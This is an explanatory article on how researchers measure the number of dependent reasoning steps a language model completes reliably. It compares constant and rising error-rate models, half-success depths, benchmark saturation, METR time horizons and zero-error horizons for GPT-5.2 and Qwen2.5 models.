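# Measuring how many reasoning steps a language model can reliably complete, so that model generations can be compared

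## What reliable reasoning depth is and which choices define it

Reliable reasoning depth is the number of dependent steps a language model can complete before its answers stop being trustworthy. Language models do well on problems that need one or two steps and worse on problems of the same kind that need twenty. Researchers want a single number for the point where the decline becomes unacceptable, so that they can compare models within and across generations. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how many steps a model can reliably execute. The answer depends on what "reliably" and "step" mean, and researchers have agreed on neither.

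### A chain of deductions

Take four statements. Parcel 17 came from the Oslo depot. Every parcel from the Oslo depot travels by rail. Every parcel that travels by rail goes over the scales. Every parcel that goes over the scales carries a green label. Does parcel 17 carry a green label?

It does, and showing this takes three steps: rail, scales, label. A reasoning step is one application of a rule to something already established. Each step depends on the result of the one before, and the *depth* of the problem is the number of these dependent steps. Adding rules about other depots would make the problem longer without making it deeper.

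If a model gets the first step right but misreads the rule about the scales as covering parcels that travel by road, it can't conclude that parcel 17 went over the scales. It then can't apply the rule about labels, and it answers no. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from arithmetic, in which a model derives a formula and substitutes the values correctly but makes a mistake in the final calculation. The answer is wrong, and a new attempt has to repeat all three steps.

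A model can make an early error and still answer correctly, because models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' own reasoning. Every model recovered some of the time, though all except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. A model can also be right by luck. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5% of right answers followed a chain with at least one wrong step. On a yes-or-no question like the one about the parcel, a model that has completely lost track still has an even chance of being right.

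### From a curve to a number

An *accuracy-depth curve* plots a model's share of correct answers against reasoning depth, using many problems of one kind at each of several depths. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) applied this method to chains of rules and facts much like the parcel example. Four models with freely downloadable weights averaged 98% correct at depth 4, just under 90% at depth 6, 84% at depth 8 and 70% at depth 10.

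The *reliable depth* is the greatest depth at which a model still meets a stated accuracy, called the *threshold*. The curve just described gives a reliable depth of 4 at a 95% threshold and 8 at an 80% threshold. The researchers tested only even depths, so the true figures could be one step higher. The reliable depth at a 50% threshold is also called the *half-success depth*.

A 50% threshold would be useless on that test because half of its queries follow from the rules and half do not, so a model that always answered no would score 50% at any depth. A threshold has to be well above the *chance level*, the accuracy that guessing achieves, to be meaningful. The half-success depth works best on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds, such as those whose answer is a long number or a full sequence of moves.

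### The constant-error model

The simplest account of why such curves fall assumes that a model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, and that it never repairs a mistake. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *d* steps with probability *p*^*d*. To find the reliable depth at a threshold *t*, set *p*^*d* equal to *t* and take logarithms of both sides:

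*d* = ln *t* / ln *p*

Sinha and colleagues derive their measure of horizon length this way. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the same exponential decline as a general law relating accuracy to question complexity.

For a model that is right on 99% of steps, the formula gives a depth of about 69 steps at a 50% threshold, 22 at 80%, 5 at 95% and exactly 1 at 99%. Accuracy is 50.5% after 68 steps and 49.98% after 69, so 68 is the last depth that passes the 50% threshold. Sinha and colleagues instead report the first depth that fails, which is 69. The table compares this model with one that makes ten times as many errors per step and one that makes a tenth as many.

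| Accuracy per step | 50% threshold | 80% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69.0 | 22.2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 692.8 | 223.0 | 51.3 | 10.0 |

A value below 1 means that the model misses the threshold even on a single step.

Under this model, raising the success threshold shrinks every language model's reliable depth by the same factor. The depth at 80% is about a third of the half-success depth, and the depth at 99% is about a seventieth. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) derives this result by analogy with radioactive decay, measuring task length by the minutes a person would need. The paper also uses the model to explain why an AI system that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both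 Monday's and Tuesday's.

Reading down a column of the table shows that cutting the error rate per step to a tenth multiplies the reliable depth by ten. Yet on a test made of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a gain of less than one percentage point and looks like stagnation. That apparent stagnation is the illusion in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper. The same arithmetic is also part of the dispute over whether new abilities really appear suddenly in larger models.

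Chapra and colleagues fitted the formula to five models and found that it explained more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on two of the three kinds of task they tested. Critics dispute its assumptions, however. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate per step rises as a task goes on, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) builds such growth into its equations, so the simple formula may overestimate a model's accuracy at great depth.

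Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the exponential formula is too pessimistic. They start from a well-known argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that errors compound over tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. With a 1% chance of error on each token, a 100-token passage would be entirely correct only 37% of the time. Models nonetheless write coherent pages. To explain this, Arbuzov and colleagues propose that only around 9% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest do little harm. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their proposal together on one test. Their objection also applies more to prose than to deduction. Most tokens in a page can change without harm, but in a chain like the parcel example, the answer depends on every step by design. The formula remains a sensible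 baseline for such chains, and departures from it are informative.

### Four choices behind the number

Two teams can correctly test the same model and report very different reliable depths, because the result depends on four choices each team has to make.

There is no standard success threshold. Sinha and colleagues use 50%, while *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses 90% and repeats its analysis at 85%. The unit of depth also varies. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) counts equations in one set of problems, calculator operations in a second and levels of nested code in a third. The scoring of repeated attempts matters too, because a model that solves a problem half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts but only a 6% chance of succeeding in all four. A depth measured on one *task family*, a set of problems of one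 kind whose depth can vary, may not carry over to another. Chapra and colleagues estimate from their fit that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at a depth of about 53 steps when it tracked the values of variables, but at fewer than 5 when it tracked alliances and rivalries.

The unit is the easiest of the four choices to overlook. Liu and colleagues point out that the number of steps in a problem depends on how the analyst divides it. If one team counts every two of another team's steps as one, its figure for reliable depth will be half as large, although the model and the problems are the same.

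### The ceiling effect

A test stops being useful for comparing models once its hardest questions are too easy for them, which is called the *ceiling effect*. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a working definition that counts a question as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all answered it correctly. Such a question cannot show improvement in newer models, though it might still reveal a regression.

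The effect is severe for reliable depth, because the depth being measured is greater than the test's maximum. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at or above 99% through depth 10, the deepest level tested, which shows only that their reliable depth at a 99% threshold is at least 10. Extrapolating with the constant-error formula hardly helps. A model that scores 99% at depth 10 would have a half-success depth of about 690 steps, and one that scores 99.9% would have a half-success depth of about 6,900, but on a 200-question test the first would get about two answers wrong and the second most likely none.

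METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has run into this problem repeatedly with a set of mostly software tasks that it grades by how long a skilled person needs for them. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks the larger set was also close to its limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by METR researcher Cotra (2026), puts the half-success length of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. By November METR had added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's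 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Saturation can bias comparisons between generations as well as make the newest results less certain. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that its results had become more sensitive to analysis choices as its tasks became saturated. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the half-success lengths of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so a trend line through the uncorrected results would have been too steep.

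The opposite failure occurs when every problem is too hard for an old model. Its curve stays flat at the chance level and its reliable depth is zero, the same as any other weak model's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that most of its proof tasks separate middling models very well and that none does much to separate far weaker ones. A fair comparison across generations therefore needs problems shallow enough for the oldest model to solve some and deep enough for the newest to fail some, with every model attempting the same set. Artificial chains make this easier because a computer can generate the parcel problem with 300 rules as easily as with three, while tasks graded by human working time require a person to do them.

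### What people use the number for

One use of reliable depth is deciding what to delegate to a model. The depth at which a model succeeds half the time is little help to a manager when the work has to be right, and Ord notes that useful work may require success rates of 80%, 99% or far higher. If the constant-error model held for Opus 4.6, its 12 hours at 50% success would fall to about ten minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Models can also delegate work, and *The Deterministic Horizon* concerns the depth beyond which a model should stop reasoning step by step and hand the work to a software tool.

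The other use is forecasting. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest half-success length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, mostly by extrapolating its past doubling rate. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half that figure. Such forecasts treat each doubling as equal progress, but Fithian (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Reanalysing METR's data, Fithian found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

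Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the forecasts on different grounds. Naam calculates that, at an 80% threshold, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI has reported from its internal work and 41 times Google's. Because test problems are tidier than a company's work, this gap is a strong reason not to use a benchmark's reliable depth to forecast what a model will do in an office, but a much weaker reason not to use the same benchmark to rank models.

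## Depth at which accuracy falls to one half

Two studies from 2026 summarize each model's accuracy-depth curve by its half-success depth. Chapra and colleagues assume that a model's per-step error rate stays constant, while *The Deterministic Horizon*, a conference paper by Guo, Wu and Yiu, assumes that it rises with every step. Even when both assumptions give a model the same half-success depth, they can give different estimates of how many steps it can complete at a stricter accuracy threshold.

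### A constant error rate in three task families

Each problem in Chapra and colleagues' Complexity Ceiling Benchmark consists of a starting state and a list of operations. In the first task family, the model tracks a three-by-three grid of numbers while operations rotate it, swap its corners or shift a row. In the second, it tracks seven variables that hold different digits. In the third, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry between two of ten agents. The model has to work out every relationship that follows and, at the end, state how one agent regards another.

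The researchers generated problems with 5 to 50 operations, in increments of 5. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 attempted 40 problems at each depth in each family, about 6,000 attempts in all. For each model and family, the researchers chose the per-step accuracy *p* that made the observed results most likely under the constant-error formula, in which accuracy over *N* steps is *p*^*N*. The table gives each fitted value and the half-success depth calculated from it.

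| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (9.4 steps) | 0.987 (53 steps) | 0.863 (4.7 steps) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (9.6) | 0.950 (13.5) | 0.736 (2.3) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0.924 (8.8) | 0.955 (15.1) | 0.684 (1.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (1.5) | 0.767 (2.6) | at the floor of 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 (1.9) | 0.634 (1.5) | at the floor of 0.5 |

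The fitting procedure did not allow values below 0.5, so the two entries at 0.5 mean only that those models showed no measurable ability.

Accuracy can fall to one half within a few steps even when per-step accuracy sounds high. At a per-step accuracy of 0.863, this happens after 0.693 / 0.147, or 4.7, steps, and at 0.92 it happens after 8.3. Chapra and colleagues advise against relying on a model below 0.93 for more than about 20 steps, but a model at 0.93 would have only 23% accuracy at step 20. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's per-step accuracy on variables is 0.985 to 0.989, which puts the depth at which accuracy falls to one half between 46 and 63 steps.

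Some of the fitted depths do not match the models' observed accuracy. Claude's fitted depth on alliances is 4.7 steps, just below the benchmark's minimum depth of 5. Claude scored 35% at depth 5, where the formula predicts 48%, and 5% at depth 10, where it predicts 23%. These scores conflict with Chapra and colleagues' statement that the fitted depth matches the point where observed accuracy crosses 50%. A constant-error curve fitted to the depth-5 result alone would give about 3.3 steps. The published value is higher because Claude also solved 9 of the 240 alliance problems with 25 or more steps, where the formula predicts about 2 correct answers. Some of those 9 were probably lucky, since more than half of Claude's right answers in this family followed a faulty chain of reasoning.

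DeepSeek's results on the variable task match the formula worst. The model scored 37.5% at depth 5 and 52.5% at depth 20, where the formula predicts 79% and 40%. A horizontal line at the model's average would fit its ten results better than the fitted curve does. Its half-success depth of 15 therefore means very little, because it got more than half the problems right only at depth 20. The formula fits the grid and variable tasks well overall, but it does not fit every model individually.

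On the grid, Claude and Gemini have nearly identical fitted values, but Claude's accuracy dropped from 57.5% at depth 5 to 25% at depth 10, while Gemini's was still 55% at depth 10 and fell to 35% at depth 15. Claude's better results on very long problems pulled its fitted value up. With 40 problems per depth, each of these percentages has a margin of error of up to 16 points, so chance may explain part of the difference.

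When an answer needs every step to be right, accuracy falls faster than Chapra and colleagues' formula predicts only if the error rate rises while the work is still correct, as Guo, Wu and Yiu propose. Chapra and colleagues consider their formula optimistic because one wrong step makes later steps more likely to go wrong, but those later errors don't lower accuracy further, since the first error has already made the answer wrong.

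### An error rate that rises with depth

The main test is a sorting puzzle. The model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must put it into a target order by swapping neighbours. For example, getting from 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 takes at least three swaps, so that puzzle would have a depth of 3. Each model attempted 5,000 puzzles with depths from 1 to 60. A program carried out the model's swaps and accepted any sequence that ended at the target, even if it was longer than necessary.

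Guo, Wu and Yiu write the error rate at step *d* as

*e*(*d*) = *e*₀ + *g* × *d* / *L*

Here *e*₀ is the baseline error rate, *g* sets how fast the error rate grows, and *L* is the number of steps over which a model can still use its own earlier work. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the researchers use 0.02, 0.15 and 150. The error rate starts at about 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, reaching 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. The data determine only the ratio of *g* to *L*, so they assumed the individual values.

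The probability of completing *d* steps without an error is approximately e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the error rates over those steps. With GPT-4o's constants, *S* is about 0.02*d* + 0.0005*d*². Accuracy is one half when *S* equals ln 2:

0.0005*d*² + 0.02*d* = 0.693

Multiplying by 2,000 gives *d*² + 40*d* = 1,386. Adding 400 to both sides gives (*d* + 20)² = 1,786, so *d* = 42.3 − 20 = 22.3 steps. This estimate is slightly too high, because multiplying the exact step probabilities gives 51.6% at 21 steps and 49.4% at 22.

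Replacing ln 2 with ln(1/threshold) in the same equation gives the depth at other accuracy thresholds. The table compares these depths with those of a constant-error model that has the same half-success depth, and therefore makes an error on 3.1% of steps.

| Threshold | Rising error rate | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 80% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

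The rising-error model completes more steps at strict accuracy thresholds because it makes fewer errors on early steps than on later ones. Beyond the half-success depth it is less accurate than the other model, and at 45 steps its accuracy is about 15%, compared with 25%.

GPT-4o's results fit a rising error rate better than a constant one. The model solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. The rising-error formula gives 78% and 35%, while the constant-error curve gives 73% and 39%. The researchers fitted the formula to these same results, so the close match is not a successful prediction. But a statistical test on the individual puzzles also rejected a constant rate. A curve with a third parameter fitted better still, but the researchers kept the simpler formula because its parameters are easier to interpret.

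Part of the rise may come from the puzzles themselves, because deeper puzzles need longer lists, which are harder to keep track of. An 8-item list, for example, never needs more than 28 swaps. Guo, Wu and Yiu checked this with other kinds of tasks whose depth grows while the size of the state stays fixed. GPT-4o's half-success depth was 21 when it simulated a simple state machine and 23 when it evaluated logic circuits, close to its result on the sorting puzzle.

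Across the twelve models, the half-success depth on the puzzle ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model tested (November 2025), reached 27. The researchers ran OpenAI's two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at medium effort and treat these two models' results as lower bounds.

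### Two definitions of the same horizon

Guo's doctoral thesis, submitted in May 2026, is also titled *The Deterministic Horizon*, but it defines the horizon as the depth up to which the per-step error rate stays below one half. The conference paper defines it as the depth at which accuracy on the whole problem falls to one half.

With GPT-4o's constants, the per-step error rate of 0.02 + 0.001*d* reaches 0.5 at *d* = 480, more than 20 times the half-success depth. With the same constants, the chance of completing 480 steps without an error would be less than one in 10^50. The depth of 480 is only illustrative, because Guo, Wu and Yiu tested no puzzle deeper than 60 steps and intended the linear formula for chains much shorter than 150 steps.

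The thesis also defines depth in a different unit, the number of reasoning steps multiplied by the number of layers (the successive stages of processing in a network). Guo gives Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, a horizon of about 27, which would be less than one reasoning step under that definition. The thesis's measurements evidently don't follow the definition. In its chart of accuracy against depth, accuracy is 50% at each model's horizon, and Guo compares the figure of 27 directly with a 12-step chain of regulatory reasoning. The numbers in both works are best read as the depths at which accuracy falls to one half.

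Both works also give a range of 19 to 31 steps, but for different sets of twelve models. The thesis covers older and smaller models, starting with GPT-2 Small from 2019. Its range is a prediction interval around measurements that run from 19 to 30.

### Does the architecture set a limit?

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the horizon comes largely from the architecture of language models, the fixed design of the network, rather than from what it learns in training. They attribute the rising error rate to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes. On their account, attention spreads more thinly as a chain of reasoning grows, and the model loses track of the current state. They also claim that one can compute the limit before deployment from the network's number of layers and its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), and that no amount of training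 changes it.

Several of their experiments fit this view. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 steps by only 0.9 percentage points. Encouraging models to reason at greater length added about one point. Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 lowered its half-success depth only from 28 to 27, so lack of space doesn't explain the decline. But the training experiment used one small model and a modest amount of data, and the researchers say larger tests are needed to separate a limit of the model from a limit of the data.

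The direct evidence that architecture affects half-success depth comes from four models. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that this depth is about 0.314 times the square root of a network's width, which matches all four models to within half a step. The four have only three different widths, 3,584, 4,096 and 8,192, and the first two are so close that the data form two clusters, which almost any rising curve can pass near. The researchers chose the constant by inspection and acknowledge that a formula based on total parameter count fits equally well.

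Llama-3.3-70B's half-success depth, one of the four data points, is also doubtful. It is 28, against 22 for GPT-4o, but Llama solved only 24.6% of puzzles deeper than 20 steps, against GPT-4o's 28.3%. If Llama's accuracy was at least 50% at every depth up to 28, and the puzzles were evenly spread within each band of depths, it could have solved at most about 11% of the puzzles deeper than 28 steps. Its accuracy would have had to fall far more abruptly just past 28 steps than the researchers' formula allows.

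The thesis has a different formula, 2.74 × ln(layers) × √ln(width), and each formula misses a measurement from the other work. For Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the thesis formula gives 36 steps, while the paper measured 28. For GPT-2 Small, the paper's formula gives about 9 steps, while the thesis measured 19 or 20. Qwen-2.5-7B, which appears in both works, has a half-success depth of 19 on the paper's sorting puzzle and between 25 and 27 on the thesis's addition, proof and navigation tasks. This suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine the depth.

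Results from outside the two works also cast doubt on the limit. Guo, Wu and Yiu say it applies to tasks that include tracking the state of a program, and Chapra and colleagues' variable problems are very similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved 55% of those problems at 50 steps, well beyond the supposed range of 19 to 31. Even within Guo, Wu and Yiu's paper, o3-mini stayed accurate for more steps than the larger o3, and the researchers suggest that its way of reasoning extended its depth beyond what architecture would predict. Their proposed mechanism is also only partly measured. The spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they attribute the rest to a second effect that they did not measure.

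Chapra and colleagues offer their own architectural explanation for the collapse on alliance problems, where all five models typically made their first error between the third and fifth steps. They don't claim to have proved it, and they had no access to reasoning models. Their prompt experiments also suggest some caution. Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems at depth 15, and instructing it to restate every relationship after each step made no difference. Labelling a numbered slot for each agent raised its score to 4.

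Models can also solve deeper problems when they have software to help. The twelve models solved 76% to 94% of puzzles deeper than 20 steps when they could call an exact puzzle solver, compared with 17% to 42% without it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* (Galanti, 2026) similarly reports that the decline in next-step accuracy on long chains largely disappears when models can write, run and revise code. A comparison between two generations therefore has to give both the same tools. The experiments in *The Deterministic Horizon* support the conclusion that twelve models released up to late 2025 fell to half accuracy at 19 to 31 steps on particular tasks, without tools. This is narrower than the claim in the conference's lay summary, which attributes the threshold to a basic limit in today's leading models.

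### Why one half, and why not

The best argument for a 50% threshold is that it takes fewer test problems to measure than a stricter one. Suppose a model follows the constant-error formula and researchers want to know its reliable depth to within about 10% (one standard error). If they test at that depth, they need roughly 210 problems for a 50% threshold, 500 for 80%, 1,000 for 90% and 10,000 for 99%. At strict thresholds, a given percentage change in depth changes accuracy only slightly, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can shift the estimate a lot.

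A related argument for using one half is that the accuracy curve is close to its steepest there. A symmetrical S-shaped curve is steepest at exactly one half. If the error rate per step is constant and depth is plotted on a scale of doublings, the curve is steepest at 37% accuracy, nearly as steep at 50%, and only about half as steep at 80%.

Strict thresholds also give depths of only a few steps, where a difference of one step is a large relative change. GPT-4o's depth is about 5 steps at a 90% threshold and about 2 at 95%. In Chapra and colleagues' benchmark, the best model on the grid would reach only 1.5 steps at a 90% threshold, fewer than the 5 steps in the benchmark's shallowest problem.

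The argument against 50% is that it is a poor guide to delegation. GPT-4o's accuracy falls to half at 22 swaps, but a user who needs 95% accuracy can give it only two. The half-success depth also does not show when a model should start using a tool, because the solver did better than the model at every depth in Guo, Wu and Yiu's tests. They recommend a tool-based check for safety-critical work of this kind at essentially any depth.

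Comparing model generations only by half-success depth can also hide improvements that matter to users. The training that barely helped Llama-3.1-8B on deep puzzles raised its accuracy on puzzles of up to 10 steps from 86.5% to 92.7%, cutting its errors almost in half. Its accuracy between 11 and 20 steps rose by less than four points, so its half-success depth would hardly have changed.

Reporting a second depth, where accuracy falls to 80%, would fix much of this but would take about two and a half times as many problems. Comparing the two depths would also show whether a model's error rate is constant or rising. GPT-4o's error rate rises, and its 80% depth is 41% of its half-success depth, compared with about a third under a constant rate. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested each of twelve models on 5,000 computer-generated puzzles, which was enough to estimate both depths, but they published only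 the half-success depths and a calculated 95% depth for GPT-4o.

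## The largest problem size solved without a single error

At a threshold of 100%, the constant-error formula gives a reliable depth of zero for any model that ever makes mistakes, because even a model that errs once in a million steps can fail on the first one. This threshold works only on a finite set of problems, when every problem is checked. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) uses it to define the *zero-error horizon*, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly.

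### Checking every problem

Sato fixes the model, the task and the exact wording of the prompt. *T*ₙ is the set of all problems of size *n* or smaller. *C* is the set of problems that the model answers correctly under greedy decoding, which means that it always writes the likeliest next token. The zero-error horizon (ZEH) is then

ZEH = max { *n* : *T*ₙ ⊆ *C* }

or the largest *n* for which *C* contains every problem in *T*ₙ. In multiplication, Sato measures size by the larger of the two numbers, so *T*₃ holds the nine products from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3. In parity, where the model says whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s, size is the length of the string, and *T*₃ holds 14 strings.

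A program generates every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on, until the model gives a wrong answer. If that answer comes at size *n*, the horizon is *n* − 1. Sato calls the problem that ended the run the "limiter". Anyone with access to the same model can enter the limiter to reproduce the failure and easily check whether the model erred or the marking program misread its answer. The limiter proves that the horizon is no longer than stated, but showing that it is no shorter requires the whole run.

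Complete checking also exposes a model that gives the same answer every time. Only 64 of the 2,046 possible strings of up to ten brackets are balanced, meaning every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A model that always answered "no" would be 97% accurate across all 2,046 strings, but its horizon would be 1, because it would get the two-character string "()" wrong.

### GPT-5.2's first failures

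Sato measured four horizons for the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the graph task, the model had to give the smallest number of colours needed so that no two linked nodes share a colour.

| Task | Unit of size | Horizon | Problems up to the horizon | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | larger number | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314, not 10,414 |
| Parity | string length | 4 | 30 | 11000: answered odd, not even |
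| Balanced brackets | string length | 10 | 2,046 | five opening and six closing brackets: answered balanced |
| Graph colouring | number of nodes | 4 | 75, if nodes are numbered | a five-node graph: answered three colours, not two |

The multiplication prompt told the model to "Answer with only the integer", so it could not write out its working. It almost certainly did no hidden reasoning either. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, the model skips reasoning by default and accepts a temperature setting, the usual way to request greedy decoding, only in that mode. The guide advises developers who leave reasoning off to ask the model to outline its steps, which this prompt prevented. These horizons therefore describe what GPT-5.2 can answer without working through the steps, and Sato compares the multiplication result to mental arithmetic.

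Reasoning can greatly improve the model's results, but it does not remove every failure. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of an unrelated language task, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. But when Sato gave the bracket problem to the reasoning version in ChatGPT in January 2026, it often wrongly called the string balanced. Sato doesn't report how many times it was right.

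The model had no tools because the aim was to measure the model itself. Sato acknowledges that its multiplication horizon might be infinite with a calculator, but adds that a model with a calculator may still work out small products without using it and get them wrong.

GPT-5.2 is no longer current, since OpenAI now writes its developer guidance for the GPT-6.2 family. But GPT-5.2's horizons seem to be the only ones published for a leading model. Later researchers have tested similar tasks under looser rules, so their results don't directly update Sato's figures.

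*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested five language models from several companies on parity and bracket problems, with reasoning off. A model passed if its score was at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect. For parity, where a guess is right half the time, that means 95% correct. No model passed either task at size 128, the largest tested. The smallest problems had size 8, so the results don't show whether these models can handle a five-character string.

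In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants how many times a character appeared in a row. They drew 16 random lengths within 20% of a target length and raised the target as long as the average error stayed below 5% of it. Newer models often counted further. The tolerance makes this test much more forgiving than Sato's, because a model that was always off by one at 100 characters would pass.

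Models appear to handle much larger multiplication problems when the threshold is 50% accuracy instead of zero errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% with numbers of up to eight digits, and every model failed at 15. GPT-5.2's first error came at three digits. The models and prompts also differ, but the thresholds alone can produce a large gap.

### Seven models from one family

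Sato also measured seven sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of models with downloadable weights. Each model's name gives its number of parameters in billions. The accuracy figures cover all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The last column shows the lowest and highest horizons across five wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Errors | Accuracy | Horizon, standard prompt | Range over five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
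| 0.5B | 4,412 | 55.0% | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5B | 2,360 | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3B | 2,032 | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7B | 668 | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14B | 287 | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32B | 140 | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72B | 141 | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The 32B and 72B models have nearly the same accuracy, with 140 and 141 errors, but their horizons are 33 and 42. The 32B model's horizon ended at 34 × 29, where it answered 1,006 instead of 986. The horizons seem to reflect a real difference in where the errors lie, but which model has the larger horizon depends on the prompt. When Sato called the model a calculator and asked it to compute each product, the 32B model reached 46 and the 72B model only 40.

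The 3B model is more accurate than the 1.5B model but has a shorter horizon, 15 against 20. This reversal is better supported, since the 1.5B model also had the longer horizon on three of the other four prompts. Sato's explanation is that small models recall parts of the multiplication table from their training text, which leaves gaps at unpredictable places. The 1.5B model's first error was 1 × 21, which it gave as 42. Ordinary accuracy doesn't always increase with model size either. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that a 0.8B model from the later Qwen3.5 generation got 60.8% of their multiplication problems right, against 56.4% for the 2B model.

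Sato argues that a growing horizon is a sign that a model has begun to follow the rules of multiplication. The correlation between accuracy on a product and how often that product appears in a large collection of web text fell from 0.27 in the 0.5B model to 0.04 in the 72B model. The share of errors that missed by a multiple of ten, up to 100, rose from 58% to 90%, as one would expect from mistakes in carrying. This evidence is suggestive, but orderly errors can also arise without long multiplication. Bolton and colleagues found that when the Qwen3.5 2B model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Carrying one too many or too few would have given it the opposite parity.

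### How the unit changes the result

Suppose a model gets one problem in a thousand wrong, at random. In multiplication, *T*ₙ contains *n*² products, which comes to 961 at size 31 and 1,024 at size 32, so the first error should come at around size 31 or 32. In parity, the number of strings doubles with each extra character, and *T*ₙ contains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 strings. That comes to 510 at length 8 and 1,022 at length 9, so the first error should come at around length 9. The horizon is more than three times as large for multiplication as for parity, even though the error rate is the same.

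The table shows the smallest problem size by which we expect the model to have made one error, and how that size changes when the error rate falls to a tenth of its original value.

| Task | One error in 1,000 | One error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 32 | 100 |
| Parity or brackets | 9 | 13 |
| Graph colouring, numbered nodes | 5 | 6 |

A new model that made a tenth as many errors as its predecessor would have three times the horizon in multiplication but handle only one more node in graph colouring. Someone who saw only the graph results could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

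Sato presents the horizon as more objective than accuracy, because an accuracy figure depends on the range of problems the tester picks. A tester could make the 7B model look as good as the 72B model by testing only products up to 20 × 20, where both are perfect. The horizon removes that choice, but the tester still chooses the unit of problem size. If size meant the number of digits in the larger number, every Qwen2.5 model from 1.5B to 72B would have a horizon of 1, because each is perfect on single digits and makes at least one error on two-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 would have a horizon of 2.

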